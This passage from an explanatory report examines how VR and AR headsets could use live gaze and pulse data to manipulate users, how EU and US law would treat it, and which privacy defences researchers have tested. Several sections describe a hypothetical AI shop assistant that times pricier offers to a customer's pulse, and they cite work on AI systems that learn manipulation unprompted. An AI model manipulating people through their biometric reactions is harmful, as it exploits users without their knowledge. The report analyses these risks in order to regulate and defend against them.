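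The opt-out and the inquiry concern who records, who views the recordings and what Meta trains on them. Neither addresses software that reads a wearer's emotions or uses them to influence a decision. Meta could satisfy the senators on every point without changing its terms on gaze data.

Meta has responded to complaints from people who had seen themselves in a stranger's video or had caught the glasses recording. Besides the opt-out, it changed the glasses so that they won't record if someone covers the warning light, and it introduced a line with no camera. A shopper whose headset had timed an offer to her pulse would have no similar sign that it had happened, so she wouldn't know to complain.

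### How strong the advertising incentive is

Josh Golin, who directs the campaign group Fairplay, responded to the 2026 application with the most common criticism of Meta. According to eWeek, he warned that such technology could become another tool for profiling people, and called it part of Meta's effort to "monitor every aspect of our lives" and profit from ads aimed at users' emotional vulnerabilities. When the 2022 patents came to light, Meta was earning about $85 billion a year from online advertising, which gave it a reason to want any data that would make its ads more persuasive.

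For now, few people own a device that could supply those data. Klosowski (2026) writes in *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta’s Ray-Bans* that smart glasses went from niche to mainstream within about a year, and Komando (2026), in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*, expected Samsung's camera glasses in December. But Meta's list of what it collects from its glasses and wristbands, which includes pictures, sound, location and muscle signals, does not mention gaze or facial expression.

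The incentive to use eye and face data for advertising grows with the number of headsets that can collect it, as some invented figures show. Suppose advertising on a headset earns $50 per user a year, and eye and face data would raise that by 5 per cent, or $2.50. With 200,000 suitable headsets in use, the data would bring in $500,000 a year, and a company the size of Meta would hardly risk a scandal for that. With 100 million, it would bring in $250 million, and the company might weigh the risk differently. The coming Meta VR Glasses, which will track both eyes and face, could start to move Meta towards the larger figure. Meta will also have to write terms for the glasses, because its current notices name only the Quest Pro.

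The 5 per cent is also a guess, and it may be too high. Experiments on tailored persuasion have mostly found small gains, and nobody has measured what live biometric data add to sales. If the true gain is close to zero, the incentive is too, though a company might still collect the data to find out how large the gain is.

Selling virtual goods gives companies a reason to steer users, as advertising does. Clegg described Meta's model for virtual worlds as "commerce-led", with advertisements playing a part. A platform that takes a share of every virtual jacket sold gains when a customer buys on impulse, and so does a game studio that sells extra lives. A headset maker that refused all advertising would still need to guard against manipulation in its own store.

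Personalisation can benefit users, which is one reason not to treat all of it with suspicion. Headsets can use gaze data to sharpen the image where the user is looking, and a virtual coach that detects exhaustion might prevent an injury. But a company can describe almost any adaptation as personalisation, including one that learns when a customer is least able to say no. Meta says it uses additional data to "personalise your experiences", a phrase broad enough to cover both helpful and exploitative uses.

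Having an incentive to steer customers secretly with their biometric data doesn't prove that a company does it, and none of the cases here involves a company doing so. Tone and *Rekindle* told people what they were doing. The 2022 and 2026 filings describe inventions rather than actual use, and the dispute over the glasses is about recording.

That is far from proof that no company does it. Each customer sees only one version of a scene, so she cannot tell whether an offer appeared because she hesitated or for an unrelated reason. An outside investigator could run the same app through many accounts, feed half of them recordings of eyes lingering on a product and the other half recordings of eyes passing over it, and compare the prices and offers that follow. The company could find out far more easily by checking whether its sales software receives gaze data at all.

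## What the law forbids

A European regulator can now check directly whether some shops' sales software receives customers' gaze data, while outside investigators can only guess. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to let the European Commission's AI Office demand access to certain AI systems, inspect company premises and copy data. These powers cover systems whose maker also built the general-purpose AI model behind them, and systems that belong to a very large online platform. National authorities supervise most others.

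The regulator's options for acting on its findings are less clear. No statute in the EU or the United States specifically covers a headset that times an offer to the wearer's pulse, so a case would have to rely on general rules about manipulation, personal data and unfair trading.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain AI practices and has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendments added two bans on AI-generated sexual material but left the rules on manipulation unchanged. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violations.

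To show a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority must establish four things, which the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out in 2025:

1. A company sold, supplied or used an AI system.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
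4. This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques use stimuli that a person cannot consciously perceive, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* notes that many scientists doubt such messages change behaviour. Purposefully manipulative techniques are more relevant to XR. The Commission's examples include background sounds or images that make users anxious, and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses. The manipulation does not have to be intended by anyone, because a program may learn the tactic in training. The Commission cites 2023 work by Carroll and colleagues on AI systems that manipulate without a human plan.

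The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. It is therefore wider than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires the influence to be hidden.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Debt or temporary unemployment can count as a vulnerability, but loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness could still breach Article 5(1)(a).

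The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, gives virtual reality as an example of technology that could make manipulation easier, because it allows "a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented to persons". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no separate offence, so an authority bringing a case about a headset must still prove all four elements. Recital 29 also protects lawful medical treatment, which would include exposure therapy with a patient's explicit consent, and states that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

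### A shop assistant that times its offers

Suppose a clothing chain runs a VR shop in France. A virtual assistant chats with customers while their headsets send it their pulse and pupil size. The program behind the assistant has learned from earlier visits which patterns tend to come just before a purchase. When it detects one, the assistant offers the customer a jacket that costs €40 more than a similar one. The chain's terms mention only "sensor data used to personalise your visit".

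The first element is easy to prove, since the chain uses an AI system. The second could probably be proved too, because the Commission's guidelines give almost the same example of manipulation. In it, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions for targeted advertising and offers more expensive products when a person is most likely to buy. But the Commission uses the example to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and does not say there that the practice meets every condition of the ban.

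Distortion would be harder to prove. An internal plan to catch customers when they are least able to refuse would be strong evidence of the aim. Without such a plan, the authority could look at the chain's own sales tests. Suppose 8 per cent of customers buy the more expensive jacket when the offer comes at a random moment, and 10 per cent when the program picks the moment. The chain would argue that two extra customers in a hundred is a minor influence, which the guidelines exclude. The authority could reply that the small average difference reflects a strong effect on a few people. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but the guidelines let them examine a particular person's case when the manipulation is highly personalised. They also need to show only that the distortion was likely, not that it occurred.

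The case would most probably fail on the requirement of significant harm. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The same software could therefore lead to a different outcome with a different customer.

| Version of the case | Is the harm significant? | Likely result under Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
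| A customer pays €40 more for one jacket | No | Fails |
| 100,000 customers each pay €40 more | Doubtful, despite a total of €4 million | Probably fails |
| One customer overspends by €40 a week for two years, or €4,160 | Possibly, because harm can build up over time | Uncertain |
| A customer with an intellectual disability spends €9,000 of savings | Yes | Could succeed under 5(1)(b) if the system exploited the disability |
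| Customers see their readings, know how the assistant uses them and can switch this off | No | Fails, and looks more like lawful persuasion |

The second row shows a tension in the guidelines, which treat the number of people affected as relevant but also require the effect on each individual to be "material and significant". A business that takes a small amount from each of many people could therefore escape the ban, even though this is what automated selling makes easiest.

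The disability case would depend on what the program exploited. The Commission gives the example of a system that uses emotion recognition to support people with mental disabilities but also manipulates them into buying useless health products. But the jacket program reads pulses and may have no information about who has a disability or is in debt. The guidelines distinguish targeting a vulnerable group from affecting it by accident. If the chain carried on after its sales records showed that such customers were losing their savings, its defence would be much weaker.

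In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot secretly used people's heart and eye data. This would probably be lawful under the AI Act, which exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A retailer testing timed offers on paying customers could not rely on that exemption.

Consumer law gives an authority a better chance in the case of the €40 jacket. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a buying decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission confirms that the directive does not require significant harm. The authority would still have to show that the hidden timing was misleading, aggressive or otherwise contrary to professional standards. It would also have to apply the "average consumer" test to a practice that treats every customer differently.

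### Emotion recognition at work, in school and in a shop

The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The shop's program might never label a customer as excited or anxious, but predicting that somebody is about to buy is arguably inferring an intention. The chain could respond that its software only links readings to sales, and the outcome would depend on the system's purpose.

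Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban has no significant-harm condition, so the chain would break it by using sales staff's pulses to score their confidence during VR training, even if nobody suffered. A university would also break it by tracking students' boredom through their headsets. The ban does not protect customers in a shop. The Act's preamble justifies this distinction by the imbalance of power at work and in education, although its other concern, that emotion recognition is unreliable, applies equally to a shop.

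Outside those settings, emotion recognition is lawful but classed as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and build in human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI Act rule | Does it apply to the VR shop in December 2026? |
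|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | Yes, since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Yes for staff, no for customers |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is operating | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | No, not until 2 December 2027 |

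The delay could have a lasting effect. If a company lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

For now, the shop's main specific duty is to tell customers about the emotion recognition. In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) suggests that a computer game could show a pop-up before it starts, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first exposure. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice need not state what the system is for, and a company that gives no notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

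The shop could therefore meet this duty with the words "This shop uses emotion recognition", without mentioning the timed offers. Data protection law separately requires the shop to disclose what it uses the readings for. The Commission also stresses that a notice does not make an unlawful practice lawful.

The transparency rules would also apply to Rosenberg's coffeehouse example, where a man in AR glasses overhears a virtual couple praising their car. The duty to announce an AI applies when people interact with it directly, and he is only listening. However, the Act also requires companies to label deep fakes, which under the Commission's July guidelines include invented people and objects that could plausibly exist and would falsely appear authentic. The couple and the fake jersey on a passer-by would probably both qualify. The operator would have to tell the man that the couple were artificial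 by the time he first saw them. The label would not have to name the car maker, but consumer law treats hidden commercial intent as misleading if it is likely to affect what people buy.

### Gaze and pulse under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so gaze and pulse readings linked to a customer's account are personal data. It gives stronger protection to "special categories", which include health data and biometric data that a company uses to identify somebody uniquely.

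The same eye cameras can therefore produce data in different legal categories. Under the GDPR, a headset that recognises its owner by her iris processes special-category biometric data. If it measures her pupils only to time an offer, it is not identifying her, so the stronger rule for biometric data does not apply. The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require identification, so the shop's system could still count as emotion recognition from biometric data under that Act.

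Pulse can qualify as health data if it reveals something about a person's health. A single reading of 85 beats per minute during a shopping trip reveals little, but months of readings might expose an irregular heartbeat. In a 2022 case about published declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the special categories broadly, holding that data can qualify if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. On that reasoning, gaze recordings would qualify if a company used them to work out a user's sexual orientation.

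Emotion is not among the special categories of data, such as health data, that the GDPR protects more strictly. An inference that a customer is depressed concerns her health, but an inference that she is tempted by a jacket probably does not. The ordinary rules could therefore cover a retailer's use of information about when she is most easily persuaded.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. For special-category data, a shop would normally need explicit consent. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person requested.

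Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The phrase "personalise your visit" would probably fail, because a customer could not tell from it that the shop wants to time its offers of more expensive goods. Her consent to eye tracking for selecting items by looking at them would not cover the timing of offers either. The shop would also have trouble arguing that consent was free if it turned away anyone who refused, since it can sell jackets without measuring customers' pulses.

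EU governments want to relax some of the rules for AI training. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position in October 2026 that would expressly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI on personal data. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to such training. The Council would instead apply the GDPR's existing right to object, under which a company can sometimes continue despite the objection. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that the change would reduce users' control.

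If the Council's text became law, the clothing chain could claim a legitimate interest in training its program on recordings of past customers' pulses and pupils. A customer who objected might have to explain why her situation justified an exception. She could still stop the timed offers, because the GDPR already gives people an absolute right to refuse the use of their data for direct marketing. But her old readings might stay in the training data and help the shop time its offers to other customers. Under the current GDPR, the chain would need more than a legitimate interest to use readings that counted as health data.

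### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would come closer to addressing the €40 jacket directly. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital services. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

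According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer and data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the VR shop. An authority would not have to prove significant harm or show that pupil width belongs to a special category of data. In serious cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate by itself and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

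The proposal's more specific rules would give the customer limited protection. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiles that use special-category data, which would help her only if her pulse counted as health data. Article 13 would restrict harmful personalised prices, but only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a child or vulnerable. The definition of vulnerability includes a circumstance serious enough to impair her judgement. A bereavement might qualify, but a few seconds of excitement over a jacket probably would not. Article 13 might not apply at all, because the shop is offering her a different product, not changing the price of the same one.

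The Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include one. A case about timing would therefore depend on how authorities and courts interpret "manipulate" in Article 10. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether it will protect people well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

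### Federal and state law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. If the clothing chain promised to use eye data "only to sharpen the picture" and then used it to time offers, the FTC would have a straightforward case. The vague wording in the chain's actual terms would make the case harder, although leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

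A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Customers can hardly avoid a tactic they don't know about. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness allows a small harm to a large number of people to count as substantial. The €40 that each of the 100,000 customers overpaid might therefore support an unfairness case in the United States, but probably not a case under the AI Act's ban. Under the FTC statement, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so frightening people without taking their money would be harder to challenge.

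In a 2023 policy statement, the FTC defined biometric information to include characteristic movements and gestures, and warned that collecting or using it secretly may be unfair in itself, but the statement is not a binding rule. The FTC usually cannot impose a civil fine for a first breach of section 5, so a company that invented a new tactic might at first receive only an order to stop.

State biometric laws are stricter but mostly concern identification. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent for scans of the iris, retina, face geometry, or hand geometry, and lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 in damages. The law clearly covers iris recognition at login, but it does not cover the direction of a glance. Face tracking is less clear, since the headset may scan the shape of the face to measure a smile. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court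 held that the Illinois law does not cover face data that cannot identify a person. A developer that receives only a number for the strength of a smile could rely on that ruling.

Other state laws cover more of what the shop measures:

| State law | Pulse or pupil width | Inferred emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | Not listed | Not listed |
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Vital signs count if they reveal a person's health status | Counts if it reveals mental health |
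| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Personal information if linked to a consumer | Personal information if it forms part of a profile |
| Colorado, neural-data amendment (2024) | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Washington's law requires consent to collect more health data than a requested service needs, and it lets individuals sue. California's law covers inferences about a person's psychological tendencies, behaviour and attitudes, so it could cover a profile that records when a shopper tends to give in. Consumers can ask to see such a profile or have it deleted, but the law does not generally forbid a shop from making one.

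State laws on "neural data" may not cover some of the biometric data that headsets collect. Colorado and California adopted theirs in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's definition covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The nervous system controls both the pulse and the pupils, but a camera that measures a pupil records an effect of nerve activity, not the activity itself, so a company would have a good argument that eye tracking is not neural data. That argument would be weaker for a wristband that detects electrical signals in the muscles. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, and Colorado's law applies only to data that a company uses or intends to use for identification.

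Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US company, to delete the brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The case concerned how the company kept and used the recordings, not whether it had influenced him. In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. The recommendation also covers data from outside the brain that can reveal mental states, including eye-tracking data, but it does not bind governments or companies.

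### Enforcement so far

No regulator or court appears to have penalised a company for using live biometric data to manipulate someone in virtual or augmented reality. The closest cases each involve only part of this practice.

In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded phone calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back, but had not properly told people about the analysis. The authority also rejected the bank's claim of a legitimate interest. The case shows that the GDPR can apply to commercial emotion inference even though emotion is not a special category of data.

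Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC alleged that confusing buttons in *Fortnite* had led players into charges they did not want. The case concerned influence on purchases rather than biometric sensing. Investigators could examine the buttons because every player saw the same ones. They would have found it harder to reconstruct an offer that appeared once, to one player, because her pupils had just widened.

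Recent European action against smart glasses concerns filming, as does the US senators' inquiry. According to Soares, Dutch groups including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November 2026 to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses, and expect a ruling by 24 December. German consumer groups have also taken legal action against Ray-Ban and Meta over how they sell the glasses.

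### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of the current rules point out that broad bans on unfair practices do not depend on a particular technology. Regulators applied such rules to emotion analysis in Hungary and to game design in the United States without waiting for specific laws. Soares reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, expressed confidence in the existing EU rules when she discussed smart glasses with ministers. *Digital Fairness Act*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, says that recent EU consumer reforms are "still bedding down", with cross-border investigations and class actions increasing each year. *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play*, by another law firm, Goodwin, reports a related worry that the new Act would duplicate existing rules instead of improving enforcement.

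Goodwin also gives the opposing argument, that the EU's digital laws are each "narrow by design". Before the proposal appeared, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, argued that consumer law should explicitly treat exploiting "digital asymmetry" as a breach of a trader's professional duties. Digital asymmetry here means the advantage a company has because it knows far more about the customer than she knows about its system. The VR shop is an extreme example, since the assistant may detect the customer's interest in the jacket before she has decided how she feels about it. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC supports the Digital Fairness Act because it would set clearer limits.

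In the jacket example, the supporters of existing law have a good case in principle. The shop would probably breach the GDPR's consent rules, and a consumer authority could challenge the hidden timing without proving significant harm. The main problem is detecting the practice, because an authority has little reason to inspect a shop that nobody has complained about. The AI Office's new inspection powers help only with the systems it supervises. If the chain had built its assistant on another company's model, a national authority would usually have to investigate.

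The gap is wider when nobody is selling anything. Suppose a virtual host in a social app uses visitors' pulses to make them more hostile to immigration. Consumer law concerns buying decisions, so it would probably not apply. The AI Act covers political influence, but an authority would have to link the host to significant harm, which would be very difficult if each visitor's opinion had changed only slightly. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising requires explicit consent for targeting online political adverts with personal data, and forbids profiling based on special categories of personal data. This regulation would help if a political party had paid for the host's remarks. If the app's owner were promoting their own views without payment, the visitors' best protection might be the GDPR's rules on using their pulse data.

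## Proposed safeguards and what each would stop

Laws against manipulation depend on someone discovering it, which is difficult when a system adapts in secret. Researchers have therefore proposed safeguards that would interrupt the feedback loop in which a program measures a user's reactions and adapts to them. Some keep biometric readings from the program or make them less informative, others restrict how the program may use them, and others help the user resist manipulation.

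| Part of the loop | Safeguard | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Keeping readings on the headset | On XR headsets, where they found leaks |
| Sensing and inference | Adding noise to motion data | On recordings of VR users |
| Sensing and inference | Adding noise to gaze data | On eye-tracking data, some of it from VR |
| Adaptation | Banning loops built to persuade | Not tested |
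| Adaptation | Marking paid objects and characters | Not tested, though a related XR experiment is discouraging |
| Adaptation | Showing, switching off and logging the use of body data | Not tested |
| User's response | Software that detects misleading objects | In a phone AR app |
| User's response | Warnings at the moment of a decision | Not tested |
| User's response | Training people to resist AI persuasion | In text conversations |

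### Keeping readings on the headset

With on-device processing, the headset analyses the sensor data itself and passes on only the results. Stricter designs limit the results too. *EyeSpy* describes a "gatekeeper" that gives each app the features it needs but no raw gaze data. Apple follows the same principle in promising to reveal what a wearer selects but not where they looked beforehand. These limits also withhold data from apps that could put it to good use, such as a reading tutor that could notice which words a child stumbles over.

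Gaze can still leak by other routes. Many headsets draw fine detail only where the wearer is looking, so they work harder when the wearer looks at a complicated object. *EyeSpy* found that an app without access to eye tracking can use ordinary performance measurements to infer gaze. *GAZEleak* (2026) describes an attack that needs no app. People move their heads along with their eyes, so someone watching the wearer can estimate where they are looking.

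On-device processing also doesn't stop a program on the device from adapting to the user's biometric data. Suppose the clothing chain with the VR shop installed its assistant on the customer's headset. The assistant could read her pulse, use it to time an offer, and send the chain only an order for a jacket. The chain could truthfully advertise that her biometric data never left the headset, and an investigator monitoring her internet connection would see nothing suspicious. The chain would lose recordings it might have used to train a better assistant, but to prevent the assistant from adapting to her pulse, the headset would have to withhold the readings from the assistant itself.

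### Hiding traits with noise

A headset can also alter data before sharing them. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit how much the altered data reveal. For example, suppose 100 of a game's 1,000 players are left-handed. The software flips a coin for each player. If it lands heads, the software reports the player's true dominant hand. If it lands tails, the software flips again and reports "left" for heads and "right" for tails.

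On average, the software reports "left" for 75 of the 100 left-handers and for 225 of the 900 right-handers. Someone who sees a report of "left" can therefore be only 25 per cent sure that the player is left-handed, compared with 10 per cent before seeing the report. The company can still estimate how many players are left-handed, because it knows how often the coin produces a false answer.

A left-hander is three times as likely as a right-hander to be reported as "left". Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the designer chooses. Here e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

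The protection weakens if the software flips new coins for every session. A left-hander would then be 3⁵, or 243, times as likely as a right-hander to be reported as "left" five times in a row.

Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2022), in *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, used this method in MetaGuard, which they describe as the first "incognito mode" for VR. At the start of each session, MetaGuard chooses false body measurements near the real ones and keeps them until the session ends. A player who is 1.70 metres tall might appear to be 1.61 metres tall. MetaGuard then multiplies the headset's height by 1.61/1.70, so a crouch at 0.85 metres appears at about 0.81 metres and the floor stays at zero. Simply subtracting nine centimetres would place a player who lay down below the floor, revealing that the height was false.

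To test it, the researchers replayed recordings from earlier studies with the defence switched on and repeated those studies' attacks.

| What the attacker tried to infer | Correct with no defence | Low-privacy setting | High-privacy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, to within 5 cm | 70% | 53% | 33% |
| Physical fitness | 90% | 86% | 62% |
| Room size, to within 2 square metres | 78% | 22% | 13% |
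| Dominant hand | 97% | 92.5% | 57.5% |

MetaGuard reduced attackers' ability to identify players by up to 96 per cent. But a fall in accuracy can overstate the protection. Most people are right-handed, so an attacker could still guess handedness with much better than 57.5 per cent accuracy by always answering "right".

MetaGuard can interfere with play. It disguises the dominant hand by mirroring the virtual world, which makes text appear backwards. False arm lengths can spoil a game that depends on precise reach, so players can switch individual protections off. The researchers chose the noise levels after trying the games themselves, and replayed recordings cannot show how players would adjust to a distorted body. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026) adds that live changes could give a competitor an unfair advantage, such as a longer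 reach. It considers instead having a leaderboard check the score against the real movements, then add noise before publishing the recording. This would protect players from strangers who download the recordings, but not from the leaderboard's owner.

MetaGuard protects players from game servers and other players, but not from the app on their own headset or the headset's maker. Signing in can weaken this protection further, because a shop can link a customer's sessions through her account and average the false heights to estimate her real height. MetaGuard can prevent the averaging by keeping one set of false measurements permanently, but this makes her easier to track.

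### Newer attacks and defences

Later defences use machine learning to alter movement. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) presents a method intended to disguise every direction of VR movement at once, without a separate rule for each trait, and to make the result indistinguishable from natural motion.

How well such a defence works depends on whether the attacker adapts to it. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) tested a program that slightly alters each frame of a moving skeleton, a set of points marking a person's joints. One identification program trained only on unaltered recordings correctly identified the person in 10 per cent of the altered clips from a group of 40 people. After retraining on altered clips, the same kind of program identified 43 per cent, and the strongest attacker identified 49 per cent. Guessing would score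 2.5 per cent. They conclude that their program "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize".

The correction also made useful software less accurate. Programs trained on normal movement recognised only 37 per cent of actions in the altered clips, though retraining raised this to 84 per cent, close to the 89 per cent for unaltered clips. The cameras recorded the whole body, so the figures may differ for a headset and two hand controllers.

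Gaze is harder to protect with standard differential privacy because each eye position is closely related to the one before it, and *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* notes that such correlations weaken the usual methods. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (2025) reports a machine-learning alternative that substantially reduces identification while leaving the data good enough to predict where someone will look next. But a headset that protects each kind of data separately may still leave its wearer identifiable. *GAZEleak* cites work by Aziz and Komogortsev in which attackers re-identified people by combining gaze, head and hand data, even though the researchers had applied a leading privacy method to each.

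Most of these defences hide who somebody is or what they are like, but a closed loop relies on how they are reacting. Suppose a headset disguised a shopper's pulse by adding 12 beats per minute for the whole session. If her pulse rose from 70 to 90 just after a virtual shop showed her a jacket, the shop would see it rise from 82 to 102, which is the same jump of 20. Adding different random noise to each reading would hide the jump better, but the shop could remove much of that noise by averaging several seconds of readings. Enough noise to prevent this would also make the pulse data useless to a therapist or a fitness coach.

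### Limiting stored profiles

Rosenberg proposes that the law bar AR platforms from keeping a record of what users do. A platform has to follow a user's actions in order to work, but he argues that it does not need to store them. He also wants the law to restrict the tracking and use of emotional data, and to require companies to tell people when they monitor emotional or physical reactions.

A ban on storing biometric data would make it harder to infer lasting traits, since programs in the *Beat Saber* survey became more accurate when they averaged many recordings. It would also slow a system that, like the spider program, learns about one person by trial and error. But a shop could still train a program on paid volunteers and use it on a new customer without keeping anything about her. The ban would stop a fitness coach from comparing today's effort with last month's, unless it exempted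 records that users ask to keep.

Restrictions on emotional data would have to cover biometric readings as well as any emotion inferred from them, because a reinforcement-learning program can act on the readings without identifying an emotion.

### Banning loops built to persuade

Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents try to maximise their persuasive effect on a user. Companies could still use sensors and conversational AI, but could not combine them for that purpose. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulative AI, the rule as he describes it would not require proof of significant harm. It would also apply to propaganda, which consumer law mostly does not cover.

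Taken literally, the ban would apply far beyond headsets. A text-based sales chatbot that offers a discount after a customer complains about the price also adapts its persuasion to a reaction. Lawmakers could limit the ban to feedback loops that use biometric data, but chatbots can be very persuasive without it. If biometric data adds as little persuasive power as personal profiles seem to, the narrower ban would remove only a small part of the influence.

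Therapy, games and sales can all use the same sensors and algorithms, so a ban would have to distinguish them by their goals and by who chose those goals.

| System | What the loop tries to change | Did the user choose this goal? | A workable ban would probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider therapy | Anxiety during treatment | Yes, with a therapist | Allow it |
| Horror game | Fear | Yes, by choosing the game | Allow it |
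| The same game, timing offers of extra lives | Spending | No | Forbid the timed offers |
| Fitness coach | Effort | Yes | Allow it, unless a sponsor also uses it to sell |
| VR shop assistant | Spending | No | Forbid it |

Cases are difficult when the same goal serves both users and businesses. *HeartFortress* adjusts its enemies to keep players engaged, which many players want. If a free game earned money from every minute of play, the same adjustment would also serve its advertisers, and an inspector could not tell the two purposes apart by reading the code.

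A rule about where data can go would be easier to check. It could let a game use the player's pulse to control the monster but keep the pulse from any software that chooses offers, prices or sponsored messages. An inspector could then trace where the readings go instead of trying to establish why the company wanted them. This separation could also fail, because information about the pulse could reach the sales software indirectly. If the monster always appears when the player's pulse has settled, the time of its appearance could be used to infer something about the pulse.

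The term "real-time" creates another gap, because a company could still adapt scenes to a customer's reactions more slowly. It could record her reactions today, choose a more effective scene overnight and show it to her tomorrow.

### Marking what is virtual and who paid for it

Rosenberg would also require paid virtual objects to look different from real ones, for example by glowing or shimmering. Virtual spokespeople would have to look distinct, announce when they were promoting something, and name the sponsor. He would forbid companies from giving a character the user's own facial features, voice or mannerisms. This ban would cover the technique that voters in the face-blending experiments failed to notice.

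In the coffeehouse example, these rules would require the chatting couple to shimmer and to name the car maker before praising its engine, so the man would no longer believe he was overhearing strangers. The system could still track his pupils to choose the next topic, because the rules would disclose that the couple is virtual and who sponsors it, but not that the conversation adapts to his reactions.

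Marking virtual objects may also leave much of their influence intact. Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues often acted on virtual objects they knew were not real. A shimmering object could still conceal something important, as the virtual flowers concealed the bin. When a system hides a rival product, there is nothing to mark.

Constant shimmering would also make mixed reality much less attractive. Wang and colleagues suggest marking objects clearly during work and more lightly during entertainment, which 18 of their 26 participants supported. They also propose that the headset tag every object with its origin and offer a "reality verification mode" that temporarily removes everything apps have added. This mode would expose a hidden product as well as a false one, but only if the wearer thought to use it. Wang and colleagues did not test these ideas.

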